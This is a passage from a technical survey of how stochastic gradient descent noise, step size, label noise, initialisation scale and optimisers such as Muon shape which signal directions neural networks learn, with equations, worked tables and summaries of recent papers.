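The approximation log(1 + ηs) ≈ ηs − ½η²s² fails when ηs is large. Ziyin and colleagues use the exact average instead. For a single direction near a Type-II saddle, they prove that the weight converges to zero in probability if and only if

E[log|1 + ηs|] < 0

The left-hand side is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of the logarithm. In several dimensions, each step multiplies the weights by a random matrix, and the sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent determines whether the weights grow or shrink. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a theorem in which the same sign determines whether SGD is stable at a typical global minimum.

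The exact condition allows more outcomes than the approximate one. Take the neuron f(x) = awx, and suppose the product xy is 1 on half of the examples and −0.5 on the other half. The average is 0.25, so a and w should grow with the same sign. A step on one example multiplies a + w by 1 + η·xy and a − w by 1 − η·xy. Working out the two averages gives four ranges:

| Step size η | a + w | a − w | Result |
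|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | grows | shrinks | learns the right sign |
| 1 to 1.56 | shrinks | shrinks | collapses to zero |
| 1.56 to 2.56 | shrinks | grows | learns the wrong sign |
| above 2.56 | grows | grows | diverges |

Full-batch gradient descent would multiply a + w by 1 + 0.25η at every step, so it would leave the saddle at any step size. Under the second-order formula, the collapse starts at η = 0.8 rather than 1.

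Ziyin and colleagues explain why the usual measure of stability, the mean square distance from a point, cannot detect this behaviour. At a saddle, rare runs escape and dominate the mean, so it goes to zero only for a negligible set of starting points. They tested this measure and the Lyapunov exponent on a single neuron with a smooth activation and 100 noisy examples. The loss had a sharp minimum, a flat minimum and a saddle at zero. Mean-square stability predicted that SGD would leave the sharp minimum for the flat one as the step size rose. SGD went to zero instead, as the Lyapunov exponent predicted.

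Collapse can also remove real signal. The researchers wrote 200 coefficients as products u·w and used a loss whose minima all matched the lasso solution, in which half of the coefficients were nonzero. SGD found this solution at a small step size but found sparser solutions at a large one, because setting any further pair of weights to zero gives another saddle that can attract SGD. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels, accuracy on new examples was highest at settings close to the boundary where the network starts to collapse.

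### A smaller effective start

In a diagonal network with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the mean-square noise term has a further effect. Gradient flow keeps the product uᵢvᵢ fixed at α². A finite step multiplies it by (1 + 2ηgᵢ)(1 − 2ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is now measured on that step's batch:

uᵢvᵢ ← (1 − 4η²gᵢ²)uᵢvᵢ

The terms linear in gᵢ cancel exactly. The squared terms do not, so the product shrinks whichever way the batch pushes, as long as the steps are not too large. Over the whole run,

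αᵢ² (effective) ≈ α² exp(−4η² Σ gᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all steps. The noise makes training behave as if the weights had started smaller.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) proved a continuous version of this in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. When there are fewer examples than coordinates and the targets have no errors, SGD in their model converges with high probability to the perfect fit that minimises the same penalty Q as gradient flow, but with a smaller effective α. A smaller α brings Q closer to the ℓ1 norm, so the fit is usually sparser.

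In their formula, the logarithm of the effective α falls by an amount proportional to the step size times the training loss summed over the run. Slower convergence therefore gives a stronger bias towards sparsity. The noise comes from the remaining error, so once the network fits the data, the noise disappears and the effective α stops changing.

In their simulations, they estimated 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero, from 40 examples. SGD generalised better than full-batch gradient descent from every starting scale they plotted. To test the formula, they ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed the effective α from its loss curve, and started full-batch gradient descent from that value. The two methods ended at nearly the same solution.

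### When large full-batch steps hurt

The formula with squared gradients also applies to full-batch training, since a finite step shrinks uᵢvᵢ even without randomness. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even and colleagues show that large steps help SGD but can harm full-batch gradient descent, because the two methods shrink different coordinates.

Before training, the full-batch correlation gᵢ is close to the true coefficient of coordinate i, so it is large for the few coordinates that matter and near zero elsewhere. Full-batch steps therefore reduce the effective α mainly on those coordinates. A single example gives y·xᵢ instead, and the average of (y·xᵢ)² is similar for every coordinate because y has the same variance whichever xᵢ multiplies it. SGD therefore shrinks all the effective αs by similar amounts.

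For small α, the penalty is about ln(1/αᵢ²) per unit of weight on coordinate i. Shrinking every αᵢ equally raises the penalty on all coordinates together and preserves the ℓ1 ordering of solutions. If αᵢ shrinks only on the true coordinates, the penalty on the true solution rises. Suppose the true solution is a coefficient of 1 on x₁, and another perfect fit puts a total weight of 1.1 on irrelevant coordinates. With α = 0.001, the penalty is 13.8 per unit, which gives 13.8 for the true solution and 15.2 for the alternative. If full-batch steps reduce the effective α for x₁ to a third of its value, the true solution's penalty rises to 16.0 and training leads to the wrong fit.

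Even and colleagues trained SGD and gradient descent on 20 examples with 30 coordinates, where only three of the true coefficients were nonzero, starting from α = 0.1. As they raised the step size, SGD's test error fell and gradient descent's rose. The effect is strongest just below the step size at which training diverges. There, gradient descent cannot settle at the sparse solution because the loss curves too steeply for its steps. The coefficients on the three signal coordinates oscillate, their squared gradients accumulate, and the coefficients drift towards zero. Under SGD, the fluctuations spread over all coordinates.

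Their theorem covers ordinary minibatch SGD with any sequence of step sizes, provided that training converges to a perfect fit. They prove convergence separately for step sizes below a limit. They rely on simulations for the claim that the first few steps largely determine which αs shrink, because the full sum of squared gradients is too hard to calculate.

### Label noise

Label noise, unlike minibatch noise, continues after the network fits every example. It adds a fresh random error of +δ or −δ to the target at each step, so every weight in a diagonal network still gets a random push proportional to its size.

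HaoChen and colleagues proved that training with label noise can recover a sparse target without a small initialisation. They used the model wᵢ = vᵢ² and a target with r coefficients equal to 1 and the rest zero, with on the order of r² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Every weight starts at the same value τ, which can be large, and training has three stages.

With a step size of order 1/δ, the threshold ½ηδ² is far above every signal, so all the weights shrink until none exceeds 1/d. The step size then drops to order 1/δ², which puts the threshold between the spurious correlations and the true coefficients. The true coefficients grow to within 0.1 of their targets while the others keep shrinking. A final reduction in step size removes the remaining error.

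In the second stage, weights of size 1/d are small enough for any final accuracy because the irrelevant weights decay. In training without noise, the irrelevant weights keep growing, so the theorem by Vaškevičius and colleagues required a smaller initialisation for higher accuracy.

The theorem requires an unrealistic amount of noise. δ must be at least of order τ²d², so for d = 1,000 and τ = 1 the errors added to the targets must be about a million, while the targets themselves are typically of size √r. In the researchers' experiments, which used more ordinary settings, adding label noise to large-batch training of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 improved accuracy by around 15% and matched small-batch performance.

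Adding Gaussian noise of equal size to every weight gave an improvement of only about 2%. This noise does not shrink near zero, so it does not tend to leave weights there. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when the true coefficients are all zero and there are at most d/3 examples, training with this noise has no stable long-run distribution. The zero solution is the flattest, but there are so many slightly sharper perfect fits that the noise spreads the weights over them without limit.

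Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, study a network that starts in the lazy regime, with each neuron's incoming weight vector w about 1 in length and its output weight a much smaller. For one example with error e, a step changes the difference |w|² − a² by exactly

η²e²(a²|x|² − (w·x)²)

Gradient flow keeps the difference |w|² − a² fixed. With finite steps, the difference falls while (w·x)² is larger than a²|x|², as it usually is at this initialisation when the network has many more neurons than inputs. Label noise makes the output weight a jump back and forth, while the incoming weights w shrink. If a were large and w tiny, the difference would grow, as it does in the random walk that a fixed output weight produces.

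Zhang and colleagues prove that this shrinkage takes every neuron out of the lazy regime, and that small weights then turn towards the target. There is a gap between the two proofs, because the second replaces SGD with gradient descent and assumes that both layers are already small. To connect them, the paper relies on simulations and on a simpler process in which the output weights jump among three fixed values. The theory also requires an extremely small step size and at least 1/η² examples.

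Randomly changing between 5% and 20% of CIFAR-10 labels at each step raised ResNet-18's test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over plain SGD. The trained networks also kept more of their accuracy when small weights were removed. A different image classifier, trained on 64 images from a start designed to give lazy training, followed its linearisation closely without label noise. When label noise was added, the classifier departed from its linearisation and its first-layer weights shrank.

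### Noise that changes only the timing

Other results suggest that minibatch noise often has little effect on what a network learns. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained linear networks from small initial weights with fresh examples at every step. SGD learned the singular directions of the target in the same order as gradient descent, strongest first, with the same plateaus in the loss, but it took longer over each one.

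Their analysis assumes whitened Gaussian inputs, balanced layers and weights that already line up with the target's singular directions. Under these assumptions each direction evolves separately. If it has target strength σ and current strength w, the variance of its noise is proportional to

(η/b)(σ − w)² w^(4(L−1)/L)

where L is the number of layers. The noise is therefore small at the start, when w is small, and small again once the network has learned the direction. It peaks at w = σ/2 for two layers and at w = 0.6σ for four. Corlouer and colleagues observed these peaks in trained networks, shortly before each direction reached its full strength.

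The formula also explains why the order survives. For two layers, taking logarithms as before gives a typical early growth rate of

2σ(1 − ησ/b)

If σ = 1 and η/b = 0.01, noise slows the growth by 1%. Stronger directions still grow faster as long as ησ/b is below ½. The slowdown was much larger in real SGD than in the continuous model. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the directions, while a simulation of the differential equation took 30, so the model describes the order of learning better than its speed.

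Chen and colleagues' collapse does not appear in the aligned model because a direction's noise depends only on its own remaining error. For a direction with σ = 0 and a tiny w, both the error and the noise are almost zero. In the three-signal network, every weight receives noise from the whole remaining error, including the parts that belong to x₁ and x₂. The aligned model leaves out the corresponding terms, which connect the output of one direction to the input of another. Adding label noise restores a push proportional to w, and with it a threshold like ½ηζ². Corlouer and colleagues found that real networks satisfied the alignment assumption only partly but still learned the directions in order.

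*Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) tests more broadly whether SGD noise matters when training never repeats an example. In several practical settings of this kind, the noise did not lead networks to better solutions. When the noise in a high-noise run was reduced to the level of a low-noise run, its loss curve "snapped" to the low-noise curve. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also learned similar functions. The paper proposes the "golden path" hypothesis, that SGD takes noisy steps around the path that gradient descent on the population loss would follow.

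Part of the disagreement comes from whether training uses fresh or repeated data. Pesme, Even and their colleagues study small fixed datasets, where noise affects which of the many perfect fits training reaches. With unlimited fresh examples there is only one best function, so noise has less effect on which solution training reaches. Chen and colleagues also reused a fixed dataset in their image experiments, where a longer noisy phase gave better test accuracy.

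The theory of collapse should still apply to fresh data when both layers are small. It predicts that the longer a weak direction spends below the threshold, the closer it gets to zero and the longer it takes to grow after the noise drops. The snapping conflicts with this prediction, and the quick return to the low-noise curve suggests that, in those runs, the directions that mattered for the loss were mostly above the threshold, or had not been below it long enough to shrink far.

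## When do signal-free directions fail to stay near zero?

Small weights keep the signal-free directions near zero because both the average update and the noise in those directions shrink with the weights. A network initialised at ordinary size has large signal-free components from the first step, and training has to remove them.

### Weights that start at ordinary size

Take a linear network with one hidden neuron and many outputs, f(x) = u(w·x), where w lists the incoming weights and u the outgoing ones. The inputs are whitened, and the target has the same form with weight vectors of length 1. To keep the equations short, let both layers start with the same component p along their target vector and the same perpendicular component s. Gradient flow gives

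dp/dt = p(1 − p² − s²),  ds/dt = −s(p² + s²)

The target pushes only p. The ½E[f²] part of the loss shrinks both components at the same relative rate, p² + s². Suppose the network has 10,000 inputs and outputs and each weight vector starts with length 1, so p is 0.01:

| Time | Signal component p | Signal-free component s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
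| 3 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The loss drops to about ½ while the network unlearns its random output, stays there for a while, and drops again when the signal component grows. When p reaches 0.41, s is still 0.28. If both vectors had started with length 0.001, p would have reached 0.41 at t = 10.7, with s still at about 0.001.

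The ratio p/s is 0.01e^t for either start, so the two networks are equally clean after the same training time. The starting size determines how much irrelevant weight is left when the network has fitted the target. Training from an ordinary start takes longer when the output is a product of more factors. With four factors instead of two, the push on each signal component is proportional to the product of the other three, which is 0.000001 if each is 0.01. The signal-free parts decay long before this push matters, and the weights drift towards the flat saddle at zero and stay there for a while.

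Decay also requires the signal-free weights to affect the output, but with several neurons their effects can cancel. A pair of ReLU neurons pointing in opposite directions, ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x), equals the linear function v·x. Two such pairs, tilted 30° to either side of the signal, can add up exactly to a linear target, even though each neuron's weight vector has a signal-free component half as long as the vector itself. The loss is then zero, so the gradient is zero and these components don't shrink.

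Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove that SGD avoids these solutions if it starts small enough. For a linear target and Gaussian inputs, every neuron turns to within a small angle of the signal axis and stays there while the network fits. They then raised the starting scale in a network of 16 neurons and 20 inputs, with 20 runs at each scale and 30,000 steps per run:

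| Starting scale | Runs that fitted the target | Largest angle between a neuron and the signal axis (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.2° |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.8° |
| 0.03 | 20 | 2° |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6° |
| 0.3 | 0 | 17° |
| 1 | 0 | 44° |

The last three rows show the angles at the end of training. A leftover tilt disappears slowly because it raises the loss so little. The increase grows with the cube of the angle, so for a target of strength 1, tilting two neurons by 0.1 radians (6°) to opposite sides of the signal raises the loss by only about 0.00006.

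### Spikes in the complement

Minibatch noise can make this problem worse by organising the irrelevant weights. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer network whose target depends on a few hidden directions of a Gaussian input. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and each step uses one fresh example. The incoming weight vectors start with length about 1, and the output weights also start at ordinary size. Demir and Doğan split each neuron's incoming weights into a signal component along the hidden directions and a complement perpendicular to them.

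Let k be the number of neurons, e the error on the current example and x⊥ the irrelevant part of the input. One step changes the complement of neuron i by

−(η/k) · e · aᵢ · σ′ᵢ · x⊥

where aᵢ is the neuron's output weight and σ′ᵢ the slope of its activation on this example. Across examples x⊥ points in random directions, but on any one example all neurons move along the same x⊥. The squared part of the step therefore changes the dot product of two neurons' complements by an amount proportional to e²·aᵢaⱼ·σ′ᵢσ′ⱼ. For ReLU neurons this has the sign of aᵢaⱼ whenever it is not zero, and it adds up over training. Neurons with output weights of the same sign acquire a common irrelevant component, although no irrelevant input carries any information about the target.

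The ½E[f²] part of the loss reduces this growth but does not prevent it. To see how much the neurons share, Demir and Doğan computed the eigenvalues of the table of all these dot products. When the weights are random and there are as many neurons as inputs, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4. After training a network with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs on 2,000 examples, the largest eigenvalue, an outlier of the kind they call a spike, was 63.3 ± 1.6 over five runs.

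The spike eigenvalue divided by the number of neurons is 0.063, which is about 5.5% of the average squared length of the complement but 40 ± 3% of the average squared length of the signal component. Halving the sizes of the network and the input together roughly halved the eigenvalue, so its value per neuron stays about constant as both grow together.

A spike matters because the output averages over neurons, which mostly cancels independent fluctuations but not shared ones. If the neurons were linear and the output weights had a typical size of 1, the irrelevant inputs could add at most 0.004 to the output's variance before training and 0.063 after it. Demir and Doğan prove a corresponding result for a simplified predictor with nonlinear neurons. Its test error contains a separate variance term from the spikes, which is positive whenever the output weights transmit them to the output.

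Demir and Doğan also tested what happens without this movement. In a network with 300 ReLU neurons and 300 inputs, they froze the directions of the complement vectors and trained only their lengths, the signal components and the output weights. The test error ended lower than under full SGD, while the signal components grew at a similar rate. They caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the spikes, because freezing also stopped the growth in the complement vectors' length that noise alone causes under SGD.

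Two further restrictions left the frozen network's error essentially unchanged. The first fixed the lengths of the complement vectors, and the second forced the signal components to be proportional to the output weights. This reduced the number of trained parameters from 90,300 to 301. The procedure is unusable on real problems because it requires knowing the hidden directions in advance. The theory requires a smooth activation, but these simulations used ReLU.

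The update contains a factor of aᵢ, so tiny output weights would suppress it at the start of training. Demir and Doğan did not test small initialisations, and their result does not establish how large the spikes become once the weights of such a network have grown.

### Layers of unequal size

Unequal layers can make growth additive, as a large α does. In a diagonal network with coefficients c = a·w, the conserved imbalance is δ = a² − w². If g is the coordinate's correlation with the remaining error, then

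dc/dt = (a² + w²)g = √(δ² + 4c²) · g

Growth compounds only once c exceeds about |δ|/2. Starting from c = 0, the solution is

c = (|δ|/2) · sinh(2G)

where G is the accumulated correlation. Now let one layer start at zero and the other at some size A, so that |δ| = A². Compare a true coefficient that has grown to 1 with a spurious one that has accumulated a tenth as much correlation:

| Starting size A of the larger layer | Spurious coefficient when the true one reaches 1 |
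|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

In the last row the network does no better than linear regression at holding back the spurious coefficient, although its output starts at zero.

For a fully connected neuron, a(w·x), training also depends on which layer has larger weights. In the exact solution by Kunin and colleagues, the output's strength grows with the same square-root factor. When the output weight is much larger, w turns towards the signal almost at once, and the rest of training resembles linear regression. When the incoming weights are much larger, the output's strength settles first, and w then turns very slowly.

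Suppose a = 0.001 and w has length 10, so the network's output starts small. With 1,000 inputs, whitened data and a signal of strength 1, w has an initial overlap of about 0.03 with the signal. By t = 0.05 the output weight has settled near the value that fits the target best in w's current direction. The overlap m then grows according to

dm/dt = m(1 − m²)/|δ|

with |δ| = 100, so it takes until t ≈ 420 to reach 0.9. Until then most of the learned coefficients lie in signal-free directions.

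In ReLU networks, larger output weights help the network learn features. The incoming weights turn quickly, changing which inputs activate each neuron, even though the output weights hardly move. Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one on 100-dimensional inputs, varying the overall scale and the imbalance separately. Test error was lowest when the overall scale was small and the output weights started larger than the incoming ones. Giving the incoming layer a higher learning rate acts like giving it smaller weights, because when the layers' rates differ, the conserved quantity is the incoming layer's rate times a² minus the output layer's rate times |w|².

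Moderate imbalance between layers has a limited effect. Tsikouras and colleagues gave each neuron a random ratio between its input and output weights, while keeping their product small, as their theory requires. All 20 runs fitted, but the largest angle between a neuron and the signal axis rose from 0.7° to 11°. The neurons responsible started with very small output weights, some of which changed sign during training, and contributed almost nothing to the output.

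### A training set that repeats

In fresh data, the irrelevant part of an example has no consistent relationship with its label. If training reuses the same examples, the irrelevant part of each one perfectly predicts its label, and a network can reach zero training loss by memorising these accidental pairings.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed how learning the signal competes with memorising noise in a simple model of images. Each example has two patches. One contains the signal y·μ, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and μ is a fixed vector, and the other contains a random Gaussian vector ξ perpendicular to μ. Each neuron applies the same weights w to both patches, passes each result through the activation max(0, z)^q with q above 2, and adds the two outputs. The output weights are fixed, half of them positive and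 half negative.

On the population, every direction perpendicular to μ is signal-free. On n training examples, though, the n noise vectors ξᵢ are directions that lower the training loss. Cao and colleagues write each neuron's weights as the random start, plus a multiple of μ, plus a multiple of each ξᵢ, and follow how the multiples grow. While the output is small, the two products w·μ and w·ξᵢ grow roughly as

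d(w·μ)/dt ∝ |μ|² (w·μ)^(q−1)
d(w·ξᵢ)/dt ∝ (1/n) |ξᵢ|² (w·ξᵢ)^(q−1)

The factor 1/n appears because every example pushes the weights along μ but only example i pushes them along ξᵢ. If the weights start with typical size σ₀, w·μ starts near σ₀|μ| and w·ξᵢ near σ₀|ξᵢ|. Solving the equations, the signal escapes after a time proportional to 1/(σ₀^(q−2)|μ|^q), and the noise after n/(σ₀^(q−2)|ξᵢ|^q). The signal escapes first if

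n · SNR^q > 1

where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is |μ|/|ξᵢ|. The size σ₀ affects both times equally, so a smaller start delays the race without changing its winner. With q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the signal must be at least about a tenth as long as the noise.

The theorem of Cao and colleagues confirms this threshold up to logarithmic factors. Above it, the network learns μ, its weights along the noise vectors stay near their starting size, and the test loss is close to zero. Below it, the network memorises the noise, its weights barely move towards μ, and the test loss is large. The training loss becomes arbitrarily small in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The proof requires the dimension to be much larger than the number of examples n, at least of order n⁴ for q = 3.

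A plain ReLU network memorises noise even when it generalises well. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of data in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, but flipped each label with a small probability, so a network can fit the training set only by memorising. The slope of an active ReLU is constant, so the signal and noise coefficients grow together. The signal's coefficient becomes about n·SNR² times as large as that of each noise vector.

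On a new example, the n memorised vectors produce small random overlaps with the new noise patch. These add up to about √(n/d) times one coefficient, where d is the dimension of a patch. The signal outweighs them if n·SNR² is larger than √(n/d), which is the same as

n|μ|⁴ > σ_p⁴ d

where σ_p is the standard deviation of each noise coordinate. Kou and colleagues prove that this is the right threshold up to constants. When n|μ|⁴ is well above σ_p⁴d, the test error approaches the fraction of flipped labels, the lowest rate possible. When it is well below, the test error is at least ten percentage points higher. In high dimension, signal-free weights can therefore grow a lot on the training examples and still do little harm elsewhere.

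*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers the case of quadratic neurons. The signal and noise components then both grow exponentially, and a classifier switches from learning signal to learning noise when n·SNR² falls below a constant, as the formula above gives for q = 2. The paper also studies a similar network trained as a diffusion model, which learns to predict the random noise added to an image. Its signal and noise components grow linearly at first, so neither dominates the other. The paper proves that the training path includes a stationary point where the ratio of the signal component to the noise component is of order n·SNR².

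Multiplicative growth can also hold back useful directions. In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied data in which every example contains a weak signal and most also contain a strong one. With a small learning rate, SGD fits the training set mainly through the strong signal, so the weights hardly grow along the weak one and the network fails on new examples that contain only the weak signal.

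With large steps, the output oscillates around the label, and the weak signal keeps growing. We can see why by taking logarithms. Suppose each step multiplies the strong component by 1 + x, where x is proportional to the current error. For the component to stay bounded without dying out, the logarithms of these factors must average about zero, which requires the average of x to be about ½E[x²]. A weak component with a fraction r of the strong one's squared length is multiplied by 1 + rx, and its logarithm grows on average by

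½ r(1 − r) E[x²]

per step. For r = ¼ and swings of x around ±0.5, this is about 2.3% a step.

### Noisy labels and long training

A small initialisation delays memorisation of label errors. Tsikouras and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to a linear target, drawing each example's error once and reusing it each time that example was used in training. Their network had 336 parameters and 2,000 training examples, and without errors it fitted the target after about 8,000 steps. They trained it for 200,000 steps.

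With errors a tenth as large as the signal, the largest angle between a neuron and the signal axis was 0.03 radians (2°) at step 10,000, compared with 0.015 without errors. By step 200,000 it had grown to 0.43 radians (25°), so the worst-aligned neuron had nearly half as much weight off the axis as along it. By then the training loss was lower than any linear function could reach on those examples, so the ReLU neurons had begun to fit the errors with kinks in the output. Each neuron's share of the output, set early in training, hardly changed.

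Larger errors disturbed the directions sooner. At step 10,000, the largest angle was 0.09 radians when the errors were 0.3 times the size of the signal and 0.38 radians when they were as large as the signal. Reducing the training set to 200 examples, fewer than the number of parameters, also made overfitting start earlier.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured the same delay in fully connected classifiers trained with 20% to 80% of their labels corrupted. After five epochs (passes through the data), the networks predicted the true label for 83% to 96% of the corrupted examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and after 200 epochs the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

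Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, attribute the delay to how minibatch steps add up. Signal that many examples share builds up steadily, while the contributions from single examples add up more like a random walk.

### Inputs that vary most away from the signal

If the input distribution is symmetric about zero and the target is linear, y = θ·x, the average early push on a ReLU neuron is proportional to Σθ, whichever way the neuron points. Here Σ is the input covariance matrix. Inputs with unequal variances or correlations can therefore turn the neuron away from the signal θ, as they do a linear neuron.

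Tsikouras and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian inputs with variances between 1 and κ. When the signal lay along the direction of largest variance, every run aligned with it and fitted the target, even at κ = 1,000. They then placed the signal halfway between the directions of largest and smallest variance. At κ = 10, Σθ is 39° from the signal, and the neurons turned towards Σθ before rotating back to the signal. All runs at κ = 10 fitted the target within 40,000 steps, but training took longer at larger κ, up to 400,000 steps at κ = 100.

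The signal was hardest to learn when it lay along the direction of smallest variance. In that case every other direction has a larger variance, so even small leftover weights there have a large effect on the output. At κ = 10, no run fitted within 40,000 steps, but with steps a tenth as large, 14 of 20 fitted within 400,000.

### A start that is too small

Reducing the initialisation scale α further lengthens training. Training time grows roughly as log(1/α) for two-layer networks and as a power of 1/α for deeper ones. In ReLU networks, a smaller scale can also prevent the network from fitting its training data. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives an example in which a network of any width gets stuck at a positive loss because its neurons align too well.

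While the output is near zero, a neuron with a positive output weight turns to increase

G(w) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ ReLU(w·xₖ)

over directions w, and one with a negative output weight turns to decrease it. On a finite dataset, G has only a limited number of peaks and troughs. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, if G has no saddles, nearly every neuron that still responds to some example ends up close to one of these directions. The alignment takes a time of order log(1/λ), where λ is the initialisation scale, and the scale it requires does not depend on the width.

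Their example uses three points on a line, such as x = −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1, and a second input that always equals 1 and serves as a bias. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly with a V-shaped function. But G has a single peak, along the bias direction, and every positive neuron that responds to at least one point turns towards it. These neurons then respond to all three points and act together as one linear neuron. The best linear fit is the constant 0.7, which leaves errors of +0.3, −0.6 and +0.3.

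At this constant, the three errors' contributions to the gradient cancel for any neuron that responds to all three points. A positive neuron that responded only to the right-hand point would lower the loss, but the positive neurons all turned away from such directions during alignment. Adding a neuron with a negative output weight would raise the loss whatever its direction. Training therefore stops at a loss of 0.09, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time.

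Boursier and Flammarion's proof assumes that each output weight starts at least as large as the neuron's incoming weights, which fixes its sign for the whole run. If some incoming weights start larger, some output weights change sign during alignment. Neurons then remain available in every direction, and the network reaches zero loss on these three points. In a larger experiment, however, a network with an unbalanced start still got stuck with the equivalent of five neurons when the data required eight.

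Training stops at a simple function, the best that one neuron can do on the three points. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that such solutions fit the training data badly but may still predict new data well. They suggest that an intermediate initialisation scale may be the best compromise in practice, though it is harder to analyse than either extreme.

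## Does the separation survive other optimisers and large models?

Nearly all the growth rates so far apply to weights that move in proportion to their gradients, but engineers seldom train large models that way. Adam, long the default optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. When weights are near zero, a weak direction grows more slowly than a strong one only because its gradient is smaller, so an optimiser that rescales gradients could undo the separation.

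### Muon and equal growth

Muon keeps the singular directions of the gradient matrix and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. The result is the matrix sign of the gradient, and the update is

W ← W − η·sign(∇L)

Muon in practice approximates the matrix sign and adds momentum, a running average of past gradients. Most of the theory leaves out both.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, worked out what this update does to a linear network f(x) = UVᵀx on whitened data, with the full dataset at every step. Once the weights line up with the singular directions of the target, each direction evolves separately. Let σ be its target strength, and let p and q be the sizes of its outgoing and incoming weights, so that its current strength is w = pq. The two optimisers then give

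gradient descent: dp/dt = (σ − pq)q,  dq/dt = (σ − pq)p

Muon: dp/dt = sign(σ − pq),  dq/dt = sign(σ − pq)

Under gradient descent, the factors q and p in the gradients make growth compound at a rate set by σ. Muon discards these factors and keeps only the gradient's sign in each direction, so every direction grows at speed 1 until pq reaches σ. From a tiny equal start, p = q ≈ t, so a direction of strength σ finishes at t = √σ. Directions of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 finish at t = 1.41, 1 and 0.71, with the weakest first. A spurious direction of strength 0.01 finishes even earlier, at t = 0.1. The starting scale α has almost no effect, because the weights leave the saddle at the same speed however close to it they start.

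The equal speeds come from normalising a matrix with many singular directions. If the layer has a single neuron, its gradient is a vector, and Muon only divides that vector by its length. Rhee and colleagues analyse this case for a target with eigenvalues s and 1 and a model that uses one weight vector for both layers. The weights follow the same path as under gradient descent, but at a different speed. With s = 2 and both components starting at 0.001, the weaker component is only about 0.03 when the stronger one reaches 1. A layer with fewer neurons than the target has directions can therefore still pick out the strongest, although this takes longer when the eigenvalues are closer together. If the layer has enough neurons for every direction, the weak directions grow as fast as the strong ones.

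Although Muon escapes the saddle quickly, *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* reports that, after systematic tuning, Muon did not consistently outperform AdamW, a common version of Adam, at low-rank matrix factorisation.

### What equal growth costs

Learning all directions at equal speed is useful when the weak ones carry real information. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues) tests this on imbalanced data, where a rare class produces a weak direction that gradient descent learns late.

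Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, looked for tasks where the order of learning matters for generalisation. For the first task, they trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position indicated the label, then tested it on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed. The network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the result reversed, because the pixel had become the strong feature that SGD learned first. Learning strong features first therefore helps only if those are the features we want the network to use.

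The second task had a shared structure to learn. A linear network had seven input encodings of the numbers 1 to 4 and seven output channels, all connected through one hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights. Training covered 14 of the 49 possible input–output pairings. A rank-4 solution works for all 49, but the hidden layer was large enough to memorise the 14. The network trained with SGD reached a nearly rank-4 solution and gave the right answers for the unseen pairings. The network trained with Muon without momentum reached an equally low training loss, but it had a much higher effective rank (the number of singular values large enough to matter) and failed on the unseen pairings.

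The third test used a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which compute how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD handled −2 almost as well as 2 and relied mostly on one head. The model trained with Muon did poorly and relied on its heads more evenly. Dragutinović and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model with linear attention, gradient flow from a small initialisation learns one head at a time, while spectral flow, Muon's small-step limit, grows all heads at the same rate. The proof assumes the weights are already aligned with the data.

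The tests on the linear network and the transformer come close to measuring the mechanism because the researchers examined the trained weights as well as the accuracy. All three tasks are small, and the researchers designed two of them so that only a shared solution would generalise.

### How minibatch noise restores the order

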